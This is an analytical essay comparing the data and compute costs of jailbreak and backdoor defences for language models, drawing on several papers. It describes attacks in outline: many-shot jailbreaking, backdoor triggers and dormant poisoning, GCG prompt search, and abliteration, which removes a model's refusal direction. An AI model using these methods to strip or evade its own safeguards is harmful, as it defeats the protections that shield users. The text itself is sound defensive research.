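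A fine-tuned checker was the most effective of the five defences they built from this data. They started from Llama-Guard-2-8B, trained it further on the observed attacks, the variants and the harmless queries, and adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. With one observed example per strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions, such as attacks in Morse code instead of the Caesar cipher. These are averages over three guarded models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

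"One example" accurately describes what the provider has to observe, but the checker trains on about 6,000 generated prompts for the six strategies, plus the harmless queries. It also starts from a model already trained on somebody else's data to recognise harmful text. To obtain the observed example, someone has to notice that the attack succeeded, which Peng and colleagues assume the provider can do by analysing answers after users have received them.

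The researchers found that generating more variants per observed attack greatly improved the defence. Writing the variants also takes computation. By the 2N rule, the 70-billion-parameter model uses 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs for each token it writes, about three times the 4.8 × 10¹⁰ per token needed for full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter checker.

Another of the five defences puts demonstrations in the checker's prompt instead of training it. For each user prompt, it looks up the five most similar attacks among the observed examples and the variants. The developer has to generate and store thousands of examples and run a second model that measures similarity, though a paper could describe this as a five-example defence because the checker's prompt includes only five at a time.

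### Where a single demonstration came from

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) uses even less data. Its defence, SafeEnd, counters attackers who fill the prompt with dozens of harmful questions and answers before making their real request. SafeEnd appends one demonstration after the request, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant refuses and points to security guidelines. With 32 harmful examples in the prompt, the paper reports that this cut the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5 to 4.2 per cent on the HarmBench benchmark.

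Chen and colleagues explain the effect by comparing the prompt to training data. As they added harmful examples, the model's activations for the same request moved step by step from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of harmless ones, much as they might if the model had trained on those examples. An example of refusal should move them in the opposite direction. The paper acknowledges that this account is only approximate. In models of this type, each token draws only on earlier ones, so a demonstration placed after the request can influence what comes next but not how the model represents the request.

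The paper calls the demonstration "universally optimized" but did not optimise it. It took the demonstration from Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, who had looked for a single refusal that would repair a model after harmful fine-tuning. They collected 256 harmful requests in 11 categories and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write a refusal to each. They then searched for the best pair by minimising

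average over harmful prompts of KL(π₀ ‖ π_w) + average over task prompts of KL(π* ‖ π_w),

plus a small term that keeps the search stable. KL measures how far apart two models' output probabilities are. Here π₀ is the original safe model, π* is the damaged model, and π_w is the damaged model after further training on the chosen pair w. The best pair therefore makes the repaired model respond to harmful prompts as the original did, while it goes on responding to ordinary tasks as the fine-tuned model does.

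The search needs far more than one example. Besides the 256 candidates, it needs the original safe model as a reference, and harmful prompts and task prompts for comparing the models. In the main experiments, the harmful data consists of 100 question-and-answer pairs, and the task datasets range from 7,470 mathematics problems to more than 70,000 database questions.

*Safety at One Shot* also reports results for repairing Llama-2-7B-Chat with other single refusals. Harmful fine-tuning had raised the model's attack success rate to 95.2 per cent. A refusal to write malware lowered it to 16.4 per cent, one about financial advice to 15.2 per cent and one about illegal activity to 0.6 per cent. The refusal about security checks lowered it to 0.0 per cent. Each of these refusals removed most of the damage, so the search accounts for at most the last 16 percentage points.

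SafeEnd's result also depends on where its one demonstration goes, which a sample count doesn't record. When Chen and colleagues moved the demonstration to the start of the prompt, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 4.2 to 58.0 per cent. When they put it in the middle of the attacker's examples, the rate was 42.5 per cent.

### Examples used to choose a prompt

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that examples used to choose a prompt count as much as examples placed in it. Researchers at the time reported that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but they often chose the wording of the prompt by its score on a much larger labelled set. Anyone who has those labelled examples could also train on them. A method that uses 5 examples in the prompt and 500 to choose its wording should therefore be compared with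 training on all 505.

The argument matters only if the larger set improves the result, so Perez and colleagues tested choosing prompts without it. For each of 41 kinds of factual question, they gave each of nine models five examples and chose among about 12 prompts using only those examples. One method was cross-validation, which tests a prompt on each example in turn while the model sees the other four.

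The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best ones. They closed only 20 to 40 per cent of the gap between the average prompt and the best, and for most model sizes they had only about a 56 per cent chance of beating the average. Neither using up to 40 examples nor adding computation consistently improved the results. Much of the apparent learning from five examples had therefore depended on the examples used to select prompts.

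The models were GPT-2 and GPT-3, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording, but the counting rule applies whatever the size of the effect. Perez and colleagues recommend reporting every prompt considered and counting all examples that influenced any decision about the method. In their most extreme case, the developers of CLIP, an image classifier, reported results with "zero" examples after tuning its prompts on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

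JBShield's 30 prompts raise the same issue. Zhang and colleagues chose that number after comparing detection accuracy with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 prompts of each type on Mistral-7B. Accuracy against PAIR rose from 55 per cent with 10 prompts to 84 per cent with 30, then fell to 79 per cent with 50. The labelled prompts used to measure accuracy helped them choose the number, so by this rule those prompts also count as samples.

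The number of samples to count for SafeEnd depends on what a developer wants to do with it. Deploying the defence takes one example, because a developer can copy SafeEnd's demonstration without repeating the search, just as a developer who downloads LlamaGuard doesn't need its training data. Chen and colleagues used the same demonstration on Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reproducing the method, or adapting it to a risk that the demonstration doesn't cover, takes at least 256 samples.

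A comparison can fairly count either the samples needed to deploy a defence or the samples needed to develop it, if it uses the same count for both defences. Downloading a fine-tuned model requires no new examples, and neither does copying a demonstration. A paper that counts one copied demonstration for its own defence and every training example for the other is comparing deployment samples with development samples.

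### Fine-tuning on a single example

*Safety at One Shot* also gives evidence that fine-tuning doesn't always need hundreds of examples. The researchers first damaged three models by fine-tuning each on 100 harmful questions and answers, then trained each for ten passes on the refusal about security checks.

| Model | Attack success rate before damage | After damage | After training on one refusal |
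|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

When the researchers also fine-tuned the models on a useful task, such as mathematics or writing database queries, task performance changed by at most about 0.3 percentage points. Adding more refusals brought little further safety and reduced task performance. The utility tests did not include harmless questions that sound dangerous, so they provide little evidence about over-refusal.

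The same procedure worked on GPT-4.1, but the "one-shot" version used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten.

One example is enough here partly because the models had already learnt to refuse, and a model without that training would have no similar behaviour to recover. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B returned only to slightly below their original attack success rates. The researchers compared the weight changes from one refusal with the average over their whole safety set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main directions of change overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 for the three general refusals they tested. This suggests that training on a single refusal moves the damaged model back towards behaviour that its developer had already trained into it, probably with a great deal of safety data.

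Results on backdoors support this reading, although the experiments differ in too many ways to settle it. One of the attacks in *Safety at One Shot* teaches the model to answer harmful questions when a trigger is present. On prompts with the trigger, the single refusal lowered the attack success rate from 92.7 to 0.0 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.4 to 18.2 per cent for Mistral-7B. In the ReAgent study, even 3,000 fine-tuning samples failed to remove the backdoors. A backdoor in a model that acts through tools can make it take the wrong action on a harmless request, so that model would need to learn something other than refusing harmful questions.

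Content also mattered in the backdoor experiments of Kim and colleagues, where fine-tuning worked much better on average when the known trigger was added to the same training prompts. The number of fine-tuning samples is therefore a poor measure of how hard a problem is for fine-tuning, since thousands of the wrong kind may leave a backdoor intact, even though one well-chosen example can repair a model that has lost its refusals.

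### Comparing methods on the same samples

Researchers can test whether prompting or fine-tuning makes better use of a few examples by giving both methods the same ones. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) did this for ordinary language tasks, using the same model for both methods and repeating the comparison with models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The two methods did about equally well on test data that differed from the examples, and the results of both varied widely. Earlier comparisons had favoured prompting, but they had used models of different sizes for the two methods.

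Their study does not directly address attacks, but its design applies to them too. Chen and colleagues compared SafeEnd with several other defences without matching the samples each used. ICD used ten demonstrations, while two fine-tuning defences, MTSA and MUSE, used their own safety datasets and hours of training. On HarmBench's many-shot attack, the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B was 55.0 per cent with ICD and 4.2 per cent with SafeEnd.

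Most of SafeEnd's advantage over ICD may come from the position of its demonstration. When SafeEnd's single demonstration stood at the start of the prompt, the rate was 58.0 per cent, about the same as with ICD's ten. An experiment that put ICD's ten demonstrations at the end would help to show how much the demonstrations themselves contribute.

A matched comparison of prompting and fine-tuning would also be simple to run, because the same refusal has already been used for both on Llama-3.1-8B. Using it as a demonstration adds a few dozen tokens to every prompt, while fine-tuning on it takes ten training passes and adds nothing to later prompts. The published results don't provide the comparison, since SafeEnd was tested against prompts full of harmful examples and the fine-tuned version was tested on weights that an attacker had already changed. Researchers would have to test both against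 the same attack.

### Chance in small samples

With few examples, results also depend on which examples the researchers happened to use. The effect is easiest to calculate for a steering vector. Each contrast pair gives a slightly different direction, which consists of the direction that an unlimited number of pairs would give, δ, and a random deviation. If the deviations are independent and have a typical length of σ, averaging n pairs leaves a typical error of

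σ / √n.

Halving the error takes four times as many pairs. Eight pairs leave √(500/8) ≈ 7.9 times the error of 500.

That does not make the defence eight times worse, because even the average of eight pairs can point mostly in the intended direction. Suppose σ is twice the length of δ, so that any single pair is mostly noise. In a model with thousands of activations per layer, random deviations are almost at right angles to δ. The average of eight pairs then points about 35 degrees away from δ, the average of 30 pairs about 20 degrees, and the average of 500 about 5 degrees. The eight-pair vector's component along δ is about 82 per cent of its full length. The remaining component pushes the activations in directions unrelated to safety, which may make the model's answers worse.

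The formula assumes independent pairs, and machine-generated variants of one attack are not independent. If the deviations of any two have a correlation of ρ, then n variants are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand variants are worth about ten. A classifier may gain more from them than an average does, as it seems to have done in Rapid Response, where the variants also covered many different harmful requests.

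More samples don't remove systematic errors. JBShield takes its benign prompts from Alpaca and its harmful prompts from two other collections. If the collections also differ in style or length, that difference becomes part of the toxic direction, no matter how many pairs the developer averages.

Demonstrations and fine-tuning have no equally simple formula, so researchers have to measure the variation by repeating the experiment with different examples. *Safety at One Shot* gives an idea of its size, because it separately tested one refusal from each of 11 categories on the same damaged model. The attack success rates averaged 7.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points. Each rate comes from 330 test prompts, and at the mean rate the choice of prompts adds an uncertainty of only about 1.4 points. Most of the spread comes from the choice of training example, so a larger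 test set would hardly reduce it.

If results have a standard deviation of 5.8 points across draws of examples, the average over ten draws has a standard error of 1.8 points, and reducing that to 1 point takes about 33 draws. A single draw can't show whether a five-point difference between two defences is real. JBShield's accuracy against jailbreaks collected from social media, for example, fell from 90 per cent with 10 calibration prompts of each type to 81 per cent with 50. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, but more data usually makes overfitting less likely. With only one figure for each size, the fall could also be due to chance.

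The average can also hide bad draws. In the prompt experiments by Perez and colleagues, the prompt chosen for the largest GPT-3 model did about 40 per cent worse than the average prompt in one case in twenty. A developer who deploys a defence gets one draw, so the worst results matter as well as the mean.

Mo and colleagues chose new demonstrations for every query, so their reported attack success rates are averages over many draws from a pool larger than the few examples in each prompt. A developer who uses caching to save computation has to use the same set for every query, and that set's attack success rate could be well above or below the average.

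## Set-up cost and the volume at which it is repaid

A defence's total cost has one part that the developer pays before deployment and another that grows with use:

C(Q) = F + Q × c.

F is the set-up cost, c is what the defence adds to the cost of each response, and Q is the number of responses. A fine-tuning defence typically has a large F and a c close to zero, and a test-time defence typically has the reverse. The break-even volume is the number of responses at which the two totals are equal:

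Q* = (F₁ − F₂) / (c₂ − c₁),

where 1 stands for the fine-tuning defence and 2 for the test-time defence. Beyond that volume, fine-tuning costs less overall. If fine-tuning adds as much to each response as the test-time defence does, or more, it can never make up for a more expensive set-up. The equation compares only costs, so it is useful only for choosing between defences that both protect the model well enough.

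### Break-even volumes in the running example

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model on 500 samples of 600 tokens for three epochs, or passes over the whole set. At 6N = 4.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token, the training takes

500 × 600 × 3 × 4.8 × 10¹⁰ = 4.32 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

An H100 graphics card running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical peak, would do that work in 108 seconds. Low-rank fine-tuning would need about two thirds as much compute.

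Dividing this by each test-time defence's extra FLOPs per response gives the break-even volume, if the test-time defence needs no compute to set up and fine-tuning adds none per response. The last column multiplies F by 20, for a developer who tries 20 combinations of settings such as the learning rate, the number of epochs and the share of harmless examples.

| Test-time defence | Break-even, one training run | Time to reach it at a million responses a day | Break-even, 20 runs |
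|---|---|---|---|
| Ten perturbed copies | 375 | 32 seconds | 7,500 |
| Eight demonstrations, uncached | 3,400 | 5 minutes | 67,500 |
| 1-billion-parameter prompt checker | 43,200 | 1 hour | 864,000 |
| Eight demonstrations, cached | 127,000 | 3 hours | 2.5 million |
| Steering vector at one layer | 13 billion | 36 years | 264 billion |

Compared with every other defence except the steering vector, fine-tuning saves a large service enough compute to offset its training within a few days, even after 20 training runs. For a service with 1,000 responses a day, the savings over the small checker take 43 days to offset one run and more than two years to offset 20, by which time the developer has probably replaced the model.

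The results are sensitive to small changes in c. If fine-tuning lengthens the mean answer from 300 to 330 tokens, the break-even volume against the small checker nearly doubles, to 83,000. Fine-tuning then never breaks even against cached demonstrations, because they add less computation than the 30 extra tokens do.

The steering vector's figure of 13 billion depends on its set-up requiring no compute. If a developer tests every combination of 32 layers and five strengths on 200 prompts, the model has to generate 32,000 responses. That takes 4.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, more than nine times the compute of the single training run, so fine-tuning would use less compute from the start. If the developer also tries 20 training settings, steering again takes less compute to set up. Counting the search for only one defence can therefore reverse the result.

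Developers often don't know Q in advance, and training uses more compute than it saves if few people use the model. A simple rule is to start with the test-time defence and fine-tune once that defence has used F in total. If the test-time defence needs no set-up compute and the fine-tuned model adds none per response, this rule never uses more than twice the compute of the best choice made with hindsight. The test-time defence was the better choice if use stops before the switch, and if use continues, the developer spends 2F instead of the F needed to fine-tune at the start. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must choose between renting and buying without knowing how long the season will last.

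### Break-even volumes from measured times

Chen and colleagues report both kinds of cost for Llama-3.1-8B. Training took 5.5 hours for MTSA and 4.2 hours for MUSE, two fine-tuning defences against multi-turn attacks. The researchers measured the delay from four test-time defences on queries with 64 harmful demonstrations. Dividing the training times by these delays gives the following break-even volumes:

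| Test-time defence | Added time per query | Break-even with MTSA | Break-even with MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEnd (one demonstration) | 0.05 s | 396,000 | 302,000 |
| ICD (ten demonstrations) | 0.3 s | 66,000 | 50,000 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.9 s | 22,000 | 17,000 |
| Goal Prioritization (five candidate answers) | 7.5 s | 2,600 | 2,000 |

This division is valid only if an hour of training uses the same hardware as an hour of answering. The paper doesn't specify the graphics card or the number of cards. If training ran on eight cards and each query on one, all the break-even volumes would be eight times as high, and MUSE would need 2.4 million queries to break even with SafeEnd.

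The paper also doesn't give the length of the 64-shot queries. This length matters most for the perplexity filter, which needs an extra forward pass over the whole prompt. If the filter uses the 8-billion-parameter model, it can process about 8,400 tokens in 0.9 seconds at 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, or 22,500 at 4 × 10¹⁴. An ordinary prompt of 500 tokens would take at most about 0.05 seconds, so MUSE would need at least 280,000 ordinary queries to break even with the filter, rather than 17,000.

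SafeEnd's 0.05 seconds is also hard to interpret. Its demonstration has about 30 tokens, which the model can read in a few milliseconds. At the 25 milliseconds per written token measured in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, writing two tokens takes 0.05 seconds, so a slight difference in answer length could account for the whole delay. The break-even point is very different when counted in FLOPs, since MUSE would need about 12.6 million queries to break even with SafeEnd if it trained for 4.2 hours on one card at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second.

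Goal Prioritization adds the largest delay in this study, 7.5 seconds, because the model generates five candidate answers and ranks them. This delay depends on the implementation. PriorityGoal, the long safety prompt in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, added no measurable delay. Fine-tuning would make up for its set-up after a few thousand queries if it replaced Goal Prioritization, but might never do so if it replaced PriorityGoal.

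SafeEnd also protects better than the fine-tuned defences. Over four attacks and two benchmarks, the mean attack success rate was 2.8 per cent with SafeEnd, 30.3 with MUSE and 33.3 with MTSA. MUSE raised the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, from 9.0 to 28.0 per cent, while with SafeEnd it was 9.2. Even at volumes where MUSE takes less total compute than SafeEnd, it protects less well and refuses more harmless questions. MUSE does protect better than ICD, whose mean attack success rate was 66.5 per cent, and after about 50,000 of these queries it also takes less total compute.

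### Why adversarial training costs more

MUSE takes 4.2 hours, 140 times as long as the 108 seconds in the running example. Hardware and the amount of data may explain part of the difference, but MUSE and MTSA also need more computation per example. MTSA uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training. MUSE trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and methods of this type normally compare the model with a frozen copy of itself.

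In adversarial training, the developer also has to search for attacks. GCG, which searches over strings of characters, takes about 2,000 queries to find a successful prompt. If the model reads 100 tokens per query, one attack takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, and attacks for all 500 samples take 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or 37 times the compute of the plain training run. The model's weaknesses change as it learns, so the developer may have to repeat the search several times.

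Disturbing the model's activations directly is much cheaper, because the developer can calculate which direction does the most damage instead of trying out strings. A search step doesn't calculate weight changes, so it takes about 4N FLOPs per token. With k search steps before each training step, the compute relative to plain fine-tuning is

(4k + 6) / 6.

With ten steps, this is about 7.7. The break-even volume rises from 3,400 to about 26,000 against uncached demonstrations, and from 43,200 to about 331,000 against the small checker.

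Measured comparisons are scarce. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) describes latent adversarial training, which disturbs activations in this way, as resource-intensive but gives no hours or FLOPs. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that its own defence takes about two minutes per run on one A100 GPU, and puts the trained defences it compares at 30 to 450 times that. Those trained defences include two forms of adversarial training and two methods that reshape the model's internal representations. If the ratio refers to time on the same GPU, one run of a trained defence takes between 1 and 15 hours. At 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, that is roughly 12 to 190 times the compute of the running example. This range includes the estimate for attacks on strings and lies above the estimate for ten search steps on activations.

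### What the set-up cost usually leaves out

Muhamed and colleagues compare the methods per configuration, meaning one run with fixed settings. How much their defence saves in practice depends on how many configurations each method needs, and their defence has several settings to choose.

The defence protects openly released models against abliteration, a way of removing a model's refusals. The attacker calculates a direction d in the same way as a steering vector, from the model's mean activations on harmful and on safe prompts. Removing the component along d from the activations stops the model from refusing, usually with little loss of ability. To prevent this, the developer overwrites or adds to a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Let a be the strength of the refusal signal in an activation. For large positive a, a modified neuron adds approximately

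s × β × a² × u,

where s and β are settings and u is a decoy direction at right angles to the refusal direction. Harmful prompts produce a strong refusal signal and therefore a large decoy. The attacker's d then points mostly along the decoy, and removing it leaves the real refusal mechanism largely intact. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this cut the attack success rate of standard abliteration from 85 to 1.8 per cent. Against an attacker who repeats the procedure to remove further directions, the worst rate was 65 per cent, compared with 58 for the best trained defence.

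The developer finds the decoy directions by gradient descent on 128 harmful and 128 safe prompts, which takes two minutes. A separate automated search sets s and β. The best weighting of one part of the training objective, the layers to modify, and whether to overwrite neurons or add to them also depend on the model. If the developer has to try 100 configurations, the search takes 200 minutes. A trained defence that takes 30 times as long per run but works with published settings would need about 60 minutes. The decoy method's advantage could also grow, because trained defences have settings to search too. It disappears if the decoy method needs 30 to 450 times as many configurations as the trained defence.

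The ratio of 30 to 450 applies to particular trained defences and not to fine-tuning in general. A plain supervised run on 500 samples would take about five minutes on the same A100 at 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, only two or three times as long as one decoy run, though it might not resist abliteration.

An attacker who has the model's weights can run it without a separate checker or safety prompt, so there is no volume at which a fine-tuning defence breaks even against either one. Set-up cost is then the main quantity to compare, and an error in it affects the whole result.

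Evaluation can take nearly as much computation as the search. Kim and colleagues tested each edited model on all 14,042 questions of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, among others. At 100 tokens per question, one such test of the 8-billion-parameter model takes 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, half as much as the training run. If the developer also generates answers to 400 attack prompts for each of 20 settings, and has a 70-billion-parameter model write the training samples, the set-up cost looks like this:

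| Part of the set-up | FLOPs | Relative to one training run |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 4.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Writing 500 samples with the larger model | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| 19 further training runs | 8.2 × 10¹⁷ | 19 |
| Evaluating all 20 settings | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 13 |
| Total | 1.46 × 10¹⁸ | 34 |

A paper that reports only the final training run would leave out 97 per cent of the computation in this example. Including that computation raises the break-even volume against the small checker to about 1.5 million responses.

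The total is still only about an hour on one card running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second. If the card rents for three dollars an hour, the computation would cost less than paying an engineer to read a few of the results. For supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred samples, the main set-up expense is likely to be paying people to collect attacks, check the training answers and decide which refusals are correct. FLOP counts don't include this work, but they matter more for adversarial training and for models much larger than 8 billion parameters.

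### Paying again for each model and each attack

The developer incurs F again each time it repeats the set-up. Suppose a company runs 40 customised versions of a model, each with 1,000 responses a day. One checker can serve all 40, but the company has to fine-tune each version separately. Each version therefore takes 43 days to break even with the small checker after a single training run, even though the company serves 40,000 responses a day in total. If the company replaces the versions every month, none of them breaks even.

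New attacks can make retraining necessary too. If the developer retrains every week, one week's savings must be at least F. A service with 1,000 responses a day produces 7,000 a week, which is enough to recover the computation of one training run if the alternative is uncached demonstrations, but far too few if it is the small checker. At a million responses a day, the checker uses as much computation in a week as about 160 training runs. A large service can therefore retrain often and still save computation, although each new version also needs testing.

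The cost sometimes falls on the user who fine-tunes a model rather than on its original developer. Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, study models in which an attacker has hidden a harmful behaviour that appears only after the user fine-tunes the model on harmless data. Testing the downloaded model will not reveal this behaviour, so the user has to apply the defence during every fine-tuning run.

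Lookahead Defense starts from a set of harmful requests, the released model's own responses to them, and harmless versions of the same requests. Before each training step, it calculates how the update would change the model. It adds a penalty only if the update would make the safe response less likely on the harmful request or more likely on the harmless version. In models that act through tools or a screen, the rate of harmful actions fell from up to 93.9 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning to at most 14.2 per cent with Lookahead Defense. In text-only models, the rate of harmful responses fell from up to 92.5 per cent to at most 2.0 per cent.

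Fine-tuning takes between 1.7 and 3 times as much computation as usual if each step also checks as many tokens from the harmful requests, and as many from the harmless versions, as it trains on. The two extra forward passes raise the training compute from 6N to 10N FLOPs per training token, and the extra backward passes raise it to 18N when the penalty applies. The user also has to build the reference set, which takes three generated texts per example: the response to the harmful request, the harmless version, and a response to that version. The user can reuse the set for several fine-tuning runs of the same downloaded model, but a different model needs its own set because the responses come from the model itself.

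None of this adds compute to each response. But a user who fine-tunes often and serves few requests may use more compute overall with Lee and colleagues' method than with a checker that runs at answer time.

### Weight edits

Calculating an edit to the weights instead of training the model also adds no computation per response. Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, removes a backdoor this way once someone has identified the trigger.

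The developer first runs 100 prompts with and without the trigger and subtracts one set of mean activations from the other, which gives a backdoor direction b. A second set of 100 pairs, each with one refused and one answered harmful request, gives four directions associated with refusal, which form the columns of a matrix R. The backdoor direction overlaps with these four, so simply removing it would also weaken refusals. In one test, removing it without protecting refusals raised the rate of harmful responses by 14.0 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the full method.

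NEEDLE therefore uses the part of b at right angles to the refusal directions,

u = b − R Rᵀ b,

and changes each output matrix W in the selected layers to

W′ = W − u (bᵀ W) / ‖u‖².

The new matrix writes nothing along the backdoor direction (bᵀW′ = 0) because bᵀu = ‖u‖². What it writes along the refusal directions is unchanged (RᵀW′ = RᵀW) because u is orthogonal to every column of R. Edits to early layers still change the inputs to later layers, so the developer edits layers 12 to 34 in order and corrects the remaining drift in each with a regression.

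On the Gemma model, NEEDLE lowered the mean attack success rate over the six backdoors to 1.7 per cent, while fine-tuning with the known trigger left it at 29 per cent. On a Qwen model of the same size, the rates were 5.0 per cent with NEEDLE and 30 per cent with fine-tuning. NEEDLE reduced performance on general benchmarks by less than 1 per cent on average. Fine-tuning did better in three of the four tests with backdoors that make the model refuse harmless requests, where the backdoor and refusal directions are hard to separate.

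Kim and colleagues call NEEDLE "training-free", but I estimate that its set-up takes between 1.1 and 5.5 times as much computation as the fine-tuning it outperformed. The fine-tuning method used 100 examples for five epochs with low-rank adapters. If all texts have length L, this takes 100 × 5 × 4N × L = 2,000 NL FLOPs. NEEDLE generates up to 400 texts and reads them again to record the activations, which takes 1,600 NL. It then computes corrections using about 300 of these texts at each of 23 layers. This adds roughly 600 NL if the developer stores intermediate results and continues from the previous layer, or 9,300 NL if the model starts from the beginning each time. At 300 tokens per text, even NEEDLE's higher total takes less than two minutes on an A100 at 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, so the difference hardly matters in practice. Finding the trigger could take far more computation, and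 neither method's figures include it.

The number of repair examples is also a poor guide to how much training a fine-tuning defence does. BD-VAX, another of the methods compared, repairs the model with 200 examples, but it first trains six pairs of models on a total of 9,000 examples to find the parts that need repair. Each pair has one clean model and one with an artificial backdoor.

Chu and colleagues use a still simpler edit against jailbreaks. They start with 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as instructions for making a "bomb" or a "model". They use the model's reaction to identify attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another) that focus on the harmful word. They also find heads and neurons that push the answer towards refusal. The developer then multiplies the output weights of these components by a fixed factor, typically 2 for the top 3 per cent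 of heads and, on some models, 1.5 for the top 1 per cent of neurons.

Across six models, the edit raised the mean share of safe responses from 43 to about 70 per cent against GCG attacks generated anew for the edited models. Accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by about two percentage points on average. Five of the six models also refused more harmless requests. Mistral-7B's refusal rate on harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous rose from 31.6 to 48.3 per cent. In a separate test with three models, an average of 98 per cent of responses were safe after the edit, about the same as the 97 per cent for SmoothLLM with six copies.

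In the running example, finding the components requires responses to the 102 prompts, which would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, 3 per cent of the training run. SmoothLLM with six copies adds five responses per question, or 6.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs, so the edit would break even with it after about 20 questions. But the scaling factors need to fit the model. Chu and colleagues tried 27 combinations for the heads and nine for the neurons. On Llama-3-8B, doubling the output of the top 3 per cent of heads gave 99 per cent safe responses against GCG, but quadrupling it gave only 8 per cent. Testing all 36 combinations on 200 prompts each takes 9.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, about 70 times as much as finding the components and twice as much as the training run. Including this search raises the break-even volume to about 1,460 questions.

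The same edit can also work as a test-time defence. If a component writes Wz into the model's activations, multiplying its output by α while the model answers gives the same result as changing its weights beforehand:

α(Wz) = (αW)z.

Chu and colleagues used both versions, first scaling the outputs during inference and then writing the factors permanently into the weights. Both need the same 51 pairs and the same search, so here too the sample count does not depend on when the defence acts. The permanent version saves a few multiplications per token and needs no special software to run the model. The test-time version lets the developer switch the defence on for some requests and off for others.

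## Making the comparison fair: equal budgets and equally strong attacks

A matched comparison gives every defence the same amount of one resource and then measures how well each protects the model. The choice of resource largely determines the result, because each choice leaves some other resource uncounted.

| Resource matched | Cost left out | Tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | all compute | demonstrations if samples are few, fine-tuning if they are many |
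| Set-up FLOPs | compute per response | test-time defences |
| Per-response FLOPs | set-up compute | fine-tuning and weight edits |
| Total FLOPs at a stated volume | waiting time, memory, people's work | test-time defences at low volume, fine-tuning at high volume |

Mosbach and colleagues matched the number of samples in their study of ordinary language tasks. Suppose both methods in the running example get the same eight examples of 100 tokens. As uncached demonstrations, the examples add 1.28 × 10¹³ FLOPs to every response. Fine-tuning on them for ten epochs takes a one-time 3.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, so beyond about 30 responses it uses less compute in total. Matching only samples leaves out this difference and so favours prompting. With 500 examples of 600 tokens, it favours fine-tuning instead, because a prompt would need 300,000 tokens to hold them all.

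Comparing defences at equal set-up compute favours test-time defences. The 4.32 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs used for the single training run could instead generate about 3,400 test responses, enough to try 17 candidate prompts on 200 questions each. But this comparison leaves out later responses, and the winning prompt may double the compute for each of them. A cap on per-response compute favours fine-tuning. If a defence may add at most 10 per cent, the small checker, the cached demonstrations and the steering vector qualify, but the uncached demonstrations and the ten perturbed copies don't. Fine-tuning that leaves answer length unchanged always qualifies, even if the developer needed a thousand training runs.

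Total compute at a stated volume includes both training compute and the compute used for each response. If the defence budget is 10 per cent of the undefended compute, a developer who expects a million responses has 1.28 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to use. That is enough for 29 training runs, or for running the small checker on every prompt plus six training runs. It is enough for ten perturbed copies on only the first 11,000 responses. At 1,000 responses, the budget is 3 per cent of one training run, which is too little to fine-tune. The volume can determine which defence wins, so researchers who use this design need to justify their choice of volume.

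Researchers can also leave the budget open and plot every defence by the resources it uses and its attack success rate. One defence dominates another if it uses no more resources, protects at least as well, and does better on one of the two. The defences that nothing dominates form the cost-robustness frontier. It usually has no single winner, because stronger protection along the frontier takes more resources. The plot should also include the undefended model, at zero added resources, because any defence it dominates uses resources without lowering the attack success rate.

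### The intended operating point

Developers can reasonably object to matching budgets at all, because a comparison at a budget that neither developer would choose reveals little about either defence. SmoothLLM depends on a vote among several copies of the prompt. A 10 per cent cap rules out a second copy, and with one copy SmoothLLM only damages the prompt. Similarly, a fine-tuning recipe meant for 500 examples may fail on eight because nobody adjusted its learning rate.

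The best approach is to report each defence at its intended operating point and also plot a curve around that point. For SmoothLLM, the curve might cover two, four, six and ten copies. This takes little extra work, because a researcher who stores ten answers per prompt can count the votes of the first two, four or six afterwards. Generating ten answers for each of 400 prompts takes about 5.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, slightly more than one training run. A fine-tuning curve at 50, 150, 500 and 1,500 samples takes as much compute as 4.4 training runs. The choice of budget affects which defence ranks higher only if the two curves cross, and the crossing point is then the useful result.

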